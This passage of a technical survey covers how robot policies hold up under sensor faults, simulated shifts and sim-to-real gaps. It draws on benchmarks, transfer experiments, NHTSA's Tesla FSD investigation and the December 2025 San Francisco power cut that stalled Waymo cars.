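The designer of an uncertainty set must choose which combinations of sensor faults to allow. Ten sensors that either work or fail have 1,024 joint conditions. A set that includes all of them includes the failure of every sensor, and the robust policy may then be to stay in the dock. Allowing at most one failure reduces the set to 11 conditions but excludes fog, which can affect all the cameras at once. The designer can instead add a few specific common causes to the single failures, such as fog or a dead cable that disconnects everything on the robot's left side. The set stays small, but the designer has to know the robot's wiring and environment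 to choose these causes.

### Tests with failed sensors

A fault in one sensor can be enough to make a robot fail. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, tested a trained walking policy on a simulated Unitree Go2. Adding a constant 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second) to the robot's measured turning speed prevented it from walking properly in all 16 runs.

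Ziegler and colleagues also built a monitor that finds the faulty sensor without access to the policy's internals. It imitates the policy with a simpler model that represents each command as a regular gait plus a contribution from each sensor. When a command is unusual for that point in the stride, the model shows which sensors made it unusual. The repair replaces the suspect reading with its usual value for that point in the stride, or subtracts an estimated error.

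The repairs were tested on 20 faults, including offsets, stuck readings, drift, dropouts and spikes. Half the runs also included a brief push in a random horizontal direction. The table gives the number of runs, out of 640, in which the robot stayed up for 20 seconds and moved at roughly the commanded speed.

| Repair | Runs with successful walking |
|---|---|
| None | 259 |
| Sensor with the most unusual readings | 248 |
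| Sensor chosen by the monitor during the run | 382 |
| Sensor chosen by the monitor from earlier runs with the same fault | 429 |
| True faulty sensor | 451 |

Choosing the sensor with the most unusual readings was no better than doing nothing. A stumbling robot produces unusual readings from healthy sensors too, and replacing a healthy reading leaves the real fault in place. The monitor did much better, but it could not act until about 5.5 seconds into a run, although the fault was present from the start. By then some robots had presumably fallen.

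The size of the improvement is uncertain because Ziegler and colleagues selected some of the faults using preliminary results for their own method. Repair based on earlier runs raised success from 32% to 76% on nine of those faults and from 47% to 60% on the other eleven. Ziegler and colleagues tested only one faulty sensor at a time and leave simultaneous faults to future work.

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, compared fault types across a wider range of uses. A virtual sensor estimates a quantity that is hard to measure, such as tyre temperature, from other readings. Their benchmark has nine datasets and ten kinds of fault, which it applies at 20 levels of severity. For a reading $x_t$ in a window of $T$ steps, with severity $q$ between 0 and 1 and readings scaled to a standard deviation of 1, three of the faults are

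$$\text{bias: } x_t+3q,\qquad \text{drift: } x_t+3q\,\frac{t}{T-1},\qquad \text{stuck: } 3q.$$

Stuck sensors raised the average error the most, by 92% across models. The mildest fault, a partial clipping of extreme values, raised it by 7%. Every model did worse than a constant guess in at least one test. The model that was most accurate on clean data lost the most accuracy under faults.

These tests measure errors in an estimate that does not control anything. In a robot, an error can lead to a bad action, which puts the robot in a state where the next error matters more. The benchmark also changes one sensor at a time and leaves correlated failures to future work. Its results therefore cover the single failures in the three-camera example but not the event that causes nearly all the complete losses.

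How long a fault lasts can matter as much as its type. In *Median Temporal Ensembling*, Jiang (2026) simulated a robot arm that had to put a can in a bin. Its policy made a new plan every two control steps, so seven or eight overlapping plans covered most steps, and the arm followed their weighted average. When the cameras returned blank frames for two of every seven plans, success fell from 100% to 51%. A camera that froze for the same short period lowered success by at most 8 percentage points. Stuck sensors were the worst fault in the benchmark by Brandt and colleagues, but freezing probably did so little harm here because a frozen image is still nearly correct after a fraction of a second.

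*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of duration in a driving simulator. When an agent had a single camera view, corrupting a larger share of its images generally did more harm than making each corrupted image noisier. But according to *MEMBOT* (2025), most earlier studies tested artificial noise without modelling outages that last more than one step.

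When a fault begins also matters, because a policy with memory may have seen good data beforehand. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests this by starting camera noise and occlusion partway through a robot's task. It pairs each faulty run with a fault-free one, and the robot repeats the fault-free run's actions until the fault begins.

Zollicoffer and colleagues, unusually, tested several failures at once, corrupting up to five of a simulated car's inputs with noise, glare, jitter or delay. An ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below. Their own agent had a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what should come next, and ignored inputs that differed strongly from the prediction. Its score fell much less, though delayed images still lowered it.

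This result depends on at least one input always being intact, which is a generous condition. Four of the seven inputs were overhead views that the simulator rendered from its own data, including one showing traffic lights and one showing the route. A real car has to construct such views from its sensors, so a fault that blinds the cameras could spoil several of them at once.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

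The clearest field evidence of a common cause comes from cars. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision, after four cars using it crashed in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

FSD relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of its investigation, lists nine crashes. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's data revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD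 had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA then moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis, which will assess whether the system can detect degraded vision and alert the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026). In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla about the limits of camera-only sensing, the role of each sensor since 2020, and an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

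These crashes are good evidence that an ordinary change in the weather can degrade a car's vision without triggering a useful warning. They do not show how often this happens. NHTSA has asked for the number of miles driven with FSD but has not published a crash rate, and it says gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The investigation is still open, and its first-phase summary does not give the number of cameras affected in each crash. That number depends on the cause, since fog surrounds the whole car while low sun mainly affects the cameras that face it.

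A sensor fault and the failure to detect it can have the same cause. If the detection software estimates visibility from the camera images, it depends on the sensors it is supposed to check. Glare and fog can make both blind cameras and missed warnings more likely, so multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the risk of both happening together.

### What the defences assume

*Sensor dropout* hides some inputs during training so that the policy learns to work without them. It prepares the policy for the combinations of missing inputs that the designer includes. Suppose a robot has four cameras, and training hides each of them independently in 10% of episodes. The robot loses all four in only one episode in 10,000. If the designer also hides all four together in 2% of episodes, losing every camera becomes about 200 times more common. This change is easy to make, but the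 robot still needs a safe action to take without cameras, such as stopping.

Dropout works best with fault detection. In the benchmark by Brandt and colleagues, dropout training alone left the model's error 48% higher under faults than with healthy sensors. When a perfect detector replaced each faulty channel with its average value, the increase was only about 3%. That result requires the detector to work when the sensor fails and the remaining sensors to contain enough information, and fog could violate both conditions at once.

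Many detectors compare sensors or predictions with one another, which works only if the fault makes them disagree. Jiang replaced the weighted average of the arm's overlapping plans with their median, which ignores a few extreme values. When two of every seven plans came from blank frames, the median raised the success rate from 51% to 69%. With three, the rate rose only from 12% to 18.5%, and with four, the arm never succeeded using either method.

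Jiang also proves that comparisons of this kind cannot detect an error that shifts every reading by the same amount. Suppose three range sensors read 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 metres, and a faulty software update adds 0.5 metres to each. The differences between the readings don't change, so any test based on them gives the same result. The median moves from 3.0 to 3.5 metres, so using it does not reduce the error. To detect the fault, the robot needs a reference that the update did not affect, such as a door at a known position.

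Using different types of sensor avoids some shared causes of failure. Newsday reported in March 2026 that other self-driving cars supplement their cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The benefit depends on which causes the sensors still share. In the three-camera example, suppose that fog, glare and dust cause four-fifths of the shared failures and a common power supply causes the rest. If the designer replaces one camera with a radar that works in all three conditions, the probability of losing all three sensors falls from $5\times10^{-5}$ to about $10^{-5}$, which is still 10,000 times higher than if the sensors failed independently.

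A majority vote would hardly improve, because the two remaining cameras still fail together in fog. If both report a clear road, they outvote the working radar. To benefit from the radar, the robot has to recognise fog and stop counting the cameras as two independent votes.

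## How robust methods fare under simulated shifts

In a simulator, researchers can apply the same shifts to many trained policies and compare how much their performance drops. The broadest such comparison for reinforcement learning is RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026 with 17 robust algorithms and six ordinary ones. Its 273 test settings cover shifts in dynamics, observations, actions, delay and the appearance or layout of a task. Separate tests corrupt the rewards during training, because a trained policy no longer uses rewards.

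### How RobustRLlib scores a policy

Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times from different random starts, froze the resulting policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per setting. They then put the average return $\bar R$ on a common scale:

$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}.$$

The two reference returns are fixed for each task. For the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they are the published returns of a random policy (−20) and an expert (3,234), so a return of 1,607 scores 50. In other tasks, $R_{\max}$ is the return an ordinary algorithm achieved without any shift, so a score of 100 does not represent the same level of skill in every task.

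The main comparison uses 20 of the algorithms (14 robust and six ordinary) and 220 of the settings. In 212 of these settings, one physical quantity, such as gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction or wind, differs from its nominal value. The other eight distort the agent's actions. The main comparison therefore includes no sensor faults or delays, which appear only in smaller tests.

### Gains over ordinary training

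The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than the ordinary ones under the mildest of four levels of shift, and 5.1 points more under the strongest. For three simulated walking robots, the mildest level raises or lowers a quantity by 10%, and the strongest by 40%. Both groups performed worse as the shifts grew, and the robust algorithms' advantage was smallest at the strongest level.

These gains also depend on the ordinary algorithm each robust method builds on, so Chen and colleagues also compare each robust method with its base algorithm where a matching one exists. In the table, online methods train in a simulator, offline methods train on a fixed set of records, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

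| Type of method | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over the average of all six ordinary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Online, altered observations or experience | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, randomized or attacked simulator | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, altered or added data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, learned model of possible futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

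All three methods in the last row build on IQL, an ordinary algorithm. They beat the six-algorithm average by 9.8 points but beat IQL by only 2.5, so about three-quarters of their advantage over that average comes from IQL. The average is also an awkward baseline for online methods, because four of the six are offline algorithms that Chen and colleagues tested on a partly different list of tasks.

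Even the gains over the base algorithm reflect more than the robust method. Two of the three methods in the first row, ATLA and ATLA-SA, train against an adversary that distorts their observations. They trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it too. ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which PPO lacks, so its gain could come from the adversary, the memory or the longer training.

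DR-SAC and SAC give the cleanest comparison. Both trained for a million steps, and DR-SAC is SAC with domain randomization, so any gain comes from more varied training and not from planning for the worst case. For the walking robots, DR-SAC varied gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their nominal values. The tests change the same three quantities, with the mildest tests at the edge of the training range and the rest outside it. The benchmark therefore measures extrapolation, but only in quantities that DR-SAC had already seen vary.

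### Distance balls and randomized simulators

RFQI is the only method in the main comparison that uses a worst-case Bellman update over a distance ball. This ball is defined by total variation distance from the recorded transitions and has a radius of 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the task. RFQI has no matching base algorithm, so it does not count towards the first column of the table.

The published averages still allow a rough estimate of how RFQI and RORL score without ATLA. The table's third row groups these three methods, including RORL, which makes the policy respond similarly to similar states. Together they score only 2.9 points above the six-algorithm average. IQL scores 7.3 points above that average, and the offline version of ATLA scores 3.8 points above IQL, or 11.1 above the average. If the three methods count equally, RFQI and RORL must average about 1 point below the six-algorithm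 average and more than 8 points below plain IQL.

RFQI's poor result is weak evidence against distance balls, because RFQI differs from IQL in its whole learning procedure and made half as many updates, though with larger batches of data. Comparing it with the 6.6-point gain of the methods that randomize or attack the simulator is also unfair, because those methods train by interacting with the simulator, while RFQI learns only from recorded data. A fair test would use the same base algorithm and simulator to train one policy against a ball and another against a range of physical parameters. RobustRLlib does not include that experiment.

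Policies trained on similar sets of simulated worlds can get the same task score but differ greatly in safety because they optimize different objectives. DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO, for example, both build on PPO and were trained with randomized physics to open a drawer with a robot arm. SPiDR-PPO also restricts how hard the arm may push its joints towards their limits, and it acts more cautiously where the randomized simulators predict different outcomes. Both methods opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR-PPO stayed within the joint limit budget in 84% of episodes and DR-PPO in none.

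### Intended targets and measured strengths

In a smaller set of tests on the Hopper, Chen and colleagues applied one source of shift at a time. Among the online methods, DR-SAC, designed for changes in dynamics, did best under those changes and under delays. ATLA-SA, designed for observation errors, did best under observation and action errors. The best offline method varied with the source of shift. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target does not reliably predict where it does well.

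In the online results, both leading methods won on the source of shift they targeted and, unexpectedly, each also won on another. ATLA-SA's memory may explain its second win, since one of the action errors was a constant offset on every motor, which a policy can infer from recent experience. These results come from one simulated robot and a few settings for each source.

In one *Robust Gymnasium* experiment, a method held up well against the kind of shift it was designed for. In a door-opening task, the door's distance from the robot and the height of its handle changed together, so a policy could learn to rely on a misleading correlation. RSC, which is designed to handle such correlations, had steadier returns than ATLA and another robust method. However, the changes were also present during training, so the experiment tests learning under disturbance more than deployment in a new environment.

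There is little evidence on how the timing of a shift affects robust methods. RobustRLlib includes good tests in which the Hopper's motor strength is 0.8 throughout, falls gradually to 0.8 over 1,000 steps, or cycles between 0.8 and 1.2. But Chen and colleagues group these with other dynamics shifts and draw no separate conclusion about change over time. In *Robust Gymnasium*, OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed fixed. PPO's performance also fell more when an adversary distorted its observations every 100 steps than every 500.

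Combined shifts lower scores more than any single shift does. Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and RORL on two robots, with settings taken from earlier work on transfer to hardware. Under all the shifts at once, both methods fell below half of their normal scores. On the Hopper, delay alone lowered the score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes a balancing robot fall. On a robot arm that pushes an object to a goal, moving the goal by up to 25 cm along each axis lowered the score by about a quarter.

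Changes in dynamics did the most harm on both robots, but the shifts tested were very unequal in size. The masses of the pushing arm's links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times their nominal values, while the sensor noise was only an eighth of each reading's normal variation. The ranking of shifts in such a test depends on how large the designers make each one.

### Policies that follow written instructions

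Vision-language-action (VLA) models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most tests of their robustness use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLA models with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them. Undisturbed scores were a poor guide to robustness, as two models that both started at 95% fell to 57.4% and 49.7%. The table shows the share of its undisturbed success rate that a model kept.

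| Disturbance | Average | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the image hidden | 32.7% | 22.8% | 44.2% |
| Noise in the reported position of the hand | 39.1% | 29.3% | 50.7% |
| Motion blur | 45.9% | 2.3% | 68.6% |
| Delayed actions | 47.7% | 42.3% | 58.8% |
| Distracting extra instructions | 48.5% | 0.4% | 71.7% |

Changing the mass and friction of objects was among the mildest disturbances, and the models kept 69.7% of their success on average. This reverses the ranking from the Hopper, which is plausible because a robot arm at a table can usually recover from a small slip, while a hopping robot often cannot. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they added a VLA model to RobustRLlib: the model kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. The blur changed the image by just 13%, while a change in brightness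 altered it about seven times as much and did almost no harm. An uncertainty ball based on pixel distance would therefore wrongly rank the brightness change as the more severe shift.

Extra training can improve robustness, but mostly to the disturbances it includes. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks fixed and altered the robot's hardware and setup in 11 ways, each at five strengths. Average success across eight models fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle strength and 50.9% at the highest. Two of the models, OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-Plus, share an architecture, but OFT-Plus was also trained on disturbances that included movements of the main camera.

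| Change to the robot | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Main camera turned | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Main camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Wrist camera moved | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Commands rotated by poor calibration | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Robot's base moved | 58.9% | 60.8% |

With its extra training, OFT-Plus did much better when the main camera moved but about the same when the wrist camera moved. The training in effect enlarged its uncertainty set for a few kinds of shift and did not help with the others.

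Methods designed for robustness have added less. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a VLA model with injected noise and penalised sharp responses to small changes in the observations and abrupt updates to the policy. Its success rate was 82.5% under image disturbances and 54.8% under action noise, compared with 80.8% and 50.5% for the reinforcement learning method it extends. OpenVLA-OFT, which has no special robustness training, scored 80.6% under the same image disturbances, while the older OpenVLA scored 47.9%. As in RobustRLlib, the choice of base model mattered far more than the robust method. The protection also faded quickly, with success falling from 88.5% to 22.7% as the action noise tripled.

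Newer models may lose less performance under shift. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position could cut success from 95% to below 30%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reported a model that succeeded in 80% of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variations without training on them. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the 80% averages over every type of variation and the 30% comes from the hardest types.

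### What the scores leave open

Benchmark designers choose which shifts to score. In a pilot study for LIBERO-RIG, a delay of 400 milliseconds cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%, the largest effect of any fault. Cui and colleagues left delay out of the final score because software around the policy can fix it by waiting for the arm to settle and then planning again. That is reasonable for a test of models, but a robot without the fix would still fail. Cui and colleagues also state that their mildest fault levels do not represent measured drift on real robots.

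Implementation details can reverse a result. In LIBERO-RIG, noise in the reported hand position did almost no harm, and OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 94.7% of runs when the errors were typically 5 cm. In LIBERO-MOR, which uses the same tasks and also tests OpenVLA-OFT, no model kept more than about half of its success under noise of 1 to 5 cm. The rotation errors were larger there, which may explain part of the difference. Where the noise enters can matter too. A real encoder fault would affect both the policy and the arm's controller, and when Cui and colleagues fed noise to both, errors of 2 cm cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 47%.

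An average over test settings also doesn't show how well a method performs in the worst case. In the delivery robot example, the faster approach speed did better on average but worse than the slower one in the worst case. RobustRLlib's averages therefore favour domain randomization over methods that give up some return to protect against the worst world in their uncertainty set.

Most of these tests also change one thing at a time and, like parametric sets, cover only what the simulator can represent. In the drawer task, every physical test pushes a quantity such as friction, mass or damping beyond DR-PPO's training range, but none introduces a loose cable or gear backlash. A policy can do well on every such test because the people who designed the training and the test thought of the same parameters.

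Measurements from hardware can at least show which settings are realistic. Chen and colleagues used logs from a real robot to place its delay (83 milliseconds) and command noise at the second of four levels in their VLA tests. But they scored the policy in simulation, by how closely it followed recorded demonstrations, so the result does not show whether the real robot would complete the task. Simulated scores can be badly misleading about real performance, as they were for the racing drone policies that Ferede and colleagues trained without randomization.

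## What robot transfer failures show

Failures on hardware can reveal shifts that no simulated test includes. Engineers can also measure the sim-to-real gap closely enough to see what shape an uncertainty set would need.

### Replaying real commands in simulation

To measure the gap, an engineer records a real robot's states and commands, sends the same commands to the simulator and compares the two trajectories. The replay has to restart often from a recorded state because small errors grow quickly. In the pendulum model of a walking robot used earlier, an uncorrected lean grows more than 50-fold in a second, so an error of 0.1 degrees in the recorded starting pose becomes more than 5 degrees even if the simulated physics is perfect. The real robot's policy kept it upright by correcting its lean, but the same corrections are wrong for a simulated robot that leans differently. *QuadVerse*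 (2026), which replays about ten minutes of a four-legged robot's walking, therefore starts each simulated episode from the pose and joint positions recorded at a randomly chosen moment.

Contact makes replay more fragile. *R2S-Eval* (2026) found that a slight error in an object's position can change the moment of contact and turn a real success into a simulated failure. It therefore allows up to eight attempts, shifting the object by up to 1 cm along each axis and rotating it, and stopping at the first success. This is a sensible way to recover a matching trajectory, but a success is weak evidence that the simulator models contact correctly. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of succeeding by luck, at least one of the eight would succeed 83% of the time.

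The next step is to fit the *residual*, the part of the real movement that the simulator fails to reproduce. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, did this for a Unitree G1 humanoid that jumps and balances on one leg. They trained policies in simulation to copy human movements, ran them on the robot and recorded the results with motion capture. A second network $\Delta$ then learned to correct the recorded commands so that the simulator $f^{\text{sim}}$ reproduced what the robot had done:

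$$s_{t+1}=f^{\text{sim}}\bigl(s_t,\;a_t+\Delta(s_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

If the real motors are too weak for a jump that works in simulation, the network learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot also fails to jump. The policy trains further in this corrected simulator and then runs on the robot without the correction. Gao and colleagues report smaller tracking errors with this method than with domain randomization, fitted physical parameters, or a network that corrects the next state instead of the command.

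The pattern of residuals is more informative than the largest residual, which suggests a radius for an uncertainty set. Suppose every motor delivers 80% of the torque the policy commands, and commands range from −10 to 10 newton metres. The error is at most 2 newton metres. A set that allows any error up to that size at every step contains this shift, but it also allows a command of 1 to become −1, which makes fine control impossible. A single strength factor of 0.8 describes the same data without ever reversing a command.

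A fitted correction can also model the wrong cause of an error. If a foot sinks into soft ground and the network can only adjust motor commands, the network will fit the sinking as motor weakness, and the policy will then train with weak motors on hard floors too. *QuadVerse* avoids this by calibrating the terrain before it fits the motor correction.

The average error can be small even when rare errors are large. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as the average distance between simulated and real next-state distributions, over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. If 99 steps in 100 are off by 1 mm and the other, at contact, is off by 100 mm, the average is about 2 mm. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the dynamics gap from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's returns in simulation and on the robot. Either gap can be large while the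 other is small.

### Errors that depend on speed, history and contact

Motors are the best-measured part of the gap. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) expresses the mismatch as the relative error in how strongly a joint responds to torque. At frequency $\omega$, it is

$$\delta(\omega)=\frac{i\omega I_{\text{sim}}+D_{\text{sim}}}{i\omega I_{\text{real}}+D_{\text{real}}}-1,$$

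where $I$ is the joint's inertia, $D$ is its damping and $i$ is the imaginary unit. Damping dominates in slow movements and inertia in fast ones. For the leg actuator in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026), the measured inertia is 0.0162 kg m² and the damping 0.0972 N m s/rad, so the two matter equally at 6 radians per second, or about one cycle a second. Suppose a simulator has the right damping but only half the inertia. In movements much slower than that, the simulated and real joints agree. In much faster ones, the real joint moves half as far as the simulated one.

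The same study measured a delay of 3 ms between command and response. A delay shifts the timing of a movement without changing its size. Here the shift is about 1 degree of a 360-degree cycle at one cycle per second and 11 degrees at ten. Testing the joint at many frequencies therefore separates the three causes. The errors they produce vary greatly with speed, but three constants describe them all, which favours a parametric set over a fixed margin of error at each step.

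A single constant can't describe a motor's torque limit. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), the knee motor of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot has one limit that depends on the joint's position and another that depends on its speed, and the lower of the two applies. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) adds that the usual torque-speed limit allows too much torque for a robot that keeps running near its top speed, because less of the motor's voltage is then available to produce torque. A policy trained with the usual limit would learn to rely on torque that the real motor can't produce at those speeds.

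Because the effects of delay and backlash depend on earlier commands and movements, learned motor models often take a short history as input. *KlaskTron* (2026), a robotic version of the table game Klask, trained one on 12.5 minutes of hardware data. The model takes the last ten time steps (0.2 seconds) as input, which let it learn both the system's delay and the accelerations the motors could not achieve. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025) likewise computes a corrective torque from recent position and speed errors and needs no torque sensor.

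These models rest on the assumption that recent observations reveal the hidden causes. *World Translation* (2026) attributes this assumption to most learned dynamics models and residual methods. Recent observations probably reveal a gear's position inside its backlash gap, but they may not reveal a motor's temperature if its effect shows only during the next sprint. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) instead fits a few physical parameters, which represent history-dependent effects less well but which engineers can check and stress-test. I think the physical parameters are more useful for building an uncertainty set, because a designer can put a range around a delay but has no obvious way to put one around a neural network's weights.

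This work mostly assumes how long the errors last. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which trains a robot hand, randomly samples the width of each joint's backlash gap and the strength of each motor at the start of an episode and keeps them fixed until the end. That is realistic for gear wear, which barely changes in a minute. It is less realistic for battery voltage, which Aljalbout and colleagues note drops under load and varies with temperature and age.

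Smooth descriptions fail at contact, as in the doorway example, because surfaces switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Away from contact, the measured errors mostly follow a few constants or curves that apply throughout the robot's movements.

### Repairs and a robotic fish

Diagnosing a failure correctly can restore performance. Three cases have numbers for both the failure and the repair:

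| Robot and task | Before the correction | Correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazyflie drone, figure-eight flight | Failed | Replace a mass 30% too high with the measured one | Mean error of 2.8 cm |
| Unitree Go2, walking across a slope | Fell in 9 of 10 trials | Add slopes to training | Crossed or stopped, without falling |
| Arm placing headphones on a stand, new camera position | 5 of 30 successes | Train for consistent actions across camera views | 14 of 30 successes |

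The first two cases come from experiments described earlier, and the third is from *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026). The repair in the third case is only partial. The 95% intervals for the two success rates are roughly 7–34% and 30–64%, so some improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. The paper attributes the remaining failures to fine alignment and difficulty judging depth from an unfamiliar viewpoint. Closing a laptop lid from the new viewpoint was much easier, and the corrected policy succeeded in all 30 trials.

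In all three cases, the experimenters had introduced the shift themselves, so they had a good idea of what to correct. *ASAP* is closer to the usual situation, in which the robot moves badly and nobody knows exactly why. Its correction network can help even when the cause is unknown, but it learns only from movements the robot has already made.

A large modelling error does not always need correcting. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a robotic fish swam in a real pool using a policy trained entirely in simulation. The researchers measured the fish's motor only afterwards and found it was very different from the simulated one. For example, the real motor responded about 14 ms late, a delay missing from the simulation.

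The delay may have mattered little for the fish because it moves slowly. If a tail beats once a second, 14 ms is only 5 degrees of its cycle. For a leg that has to correct its balance ten times a second, the same delay is 50 degrees, so the correction arrives well out of phase. An uncertainty set that a walking robot needs could therefore make a swimming robot needlessly cautious.

### Moved cameras, dim lights and displaced tables

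Robots that act on camera images face changes in the scene as well as in their own mechanics. *HAF-VLA* (2026) tested one change at a time while a humanoid carried a box to a table. The table below shows how many percentage points the task score fell for the paper's own model and for Pi 0.5. Without changes, these models scored about 87% and 70%, respectively.

| Change | HAF-VLA | Pi 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
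| Dimmer lighting | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Smaller box | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Table moved 30 cm | 13.3 | 30.0 |

Both models rank the changes in the same order. The samples are probably small, since every score is a multiple of about 3.3 points. The ranking might also change with a smaller move or a darker room.

Lighting changes also did little harm in larger simulated tests. In *RoboLab* (2026), models kept success rates of 90% to 100% under new shadows, new colour temperatures and 500-fold changes in brightness, and new table textures reduced success by less than 5%. But successful runs usually required the camera on the robot's wrist to stay close to its normal position, while the external camera could be moved further. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) also found that brightness had little effect, and that Pi 0.5 depended more on its wrist camera than on its external one.

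Six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 58% success when the camera viewpoint changed and 60% when the robot changed. The benchmark's explanation is that these changes alter the relation between the image and the positions the robot has to reach, while a change in lighting does not.

At its strongest setting, *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) moves the robot's base by up to 10 cm and turns it by up to 15 degrees. In the hardware version, the arm stays bolted down and the table, objects and camera move together, 8 cm to the left and 6 cm away, which is equivalent to moving the base by 10 cm. Such a shift throws off every reach, but two distances and an angle describe all the errors. An uncertainty set that treats these errors as independent would miss this link, and the robot could not use its first missed grasp to correct the second.

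The task also affects how much harm a change does. *WLA³* (2026) tested six tasks on a real AgiBot G1 robot with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds. Its model averaged 81.9%, about 16 points more than Pi 0.5. It led by nearly 30 points on a task with trash, but the two models were within 1 point of each other on a task with a book.

If the state includes the table's position, moving the table, unlike moving the camera, puts the robot in a new state without changing the transition kernel. An exact solution to the original MDP would already cover that state. The learned policy fails because it never learned what to do there, and a larger set of kernels would not fix that.

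*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that separates these cases. When a robot's action has an unexpected result, the system rebuilds the scene in simulation and repeats the action. If the simulation reproduces the real result, the robot's learned predictions were wrong and more simulated training can help. If the results differ, the system records a sim-to-real gap.

### The San Francisco power cut

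On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Dozens of Waymo robotaxis blocked streets. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

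Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems until about 5 pm, when requests rose far above normal, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, although some had other causes, such as congestion. Waymo initially kept the number confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on its silence.

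Other accounts support much of this. The county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which fits Waymo's statement that more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The authority also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

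The accounts differ more on the consequences. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that emergency crews moved but declines to speculate about the effect on the crews' work. SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* adds that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes.

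Accounts of when the trouble began may also conflict. The city's emergency director, quoted in The Voice of San Francisco, said it started almost immediately, "just as the city went dark". That contradicts Waymo's account of a smooth afternoon if it refers to the first outages, but not if it refers to nightfall, which came just before 5 pm.

The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and Waymo's own facilities lost power. In its explanation to the regulator, Waymo blamed the stops on the number of requests and did not mention phone networks. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

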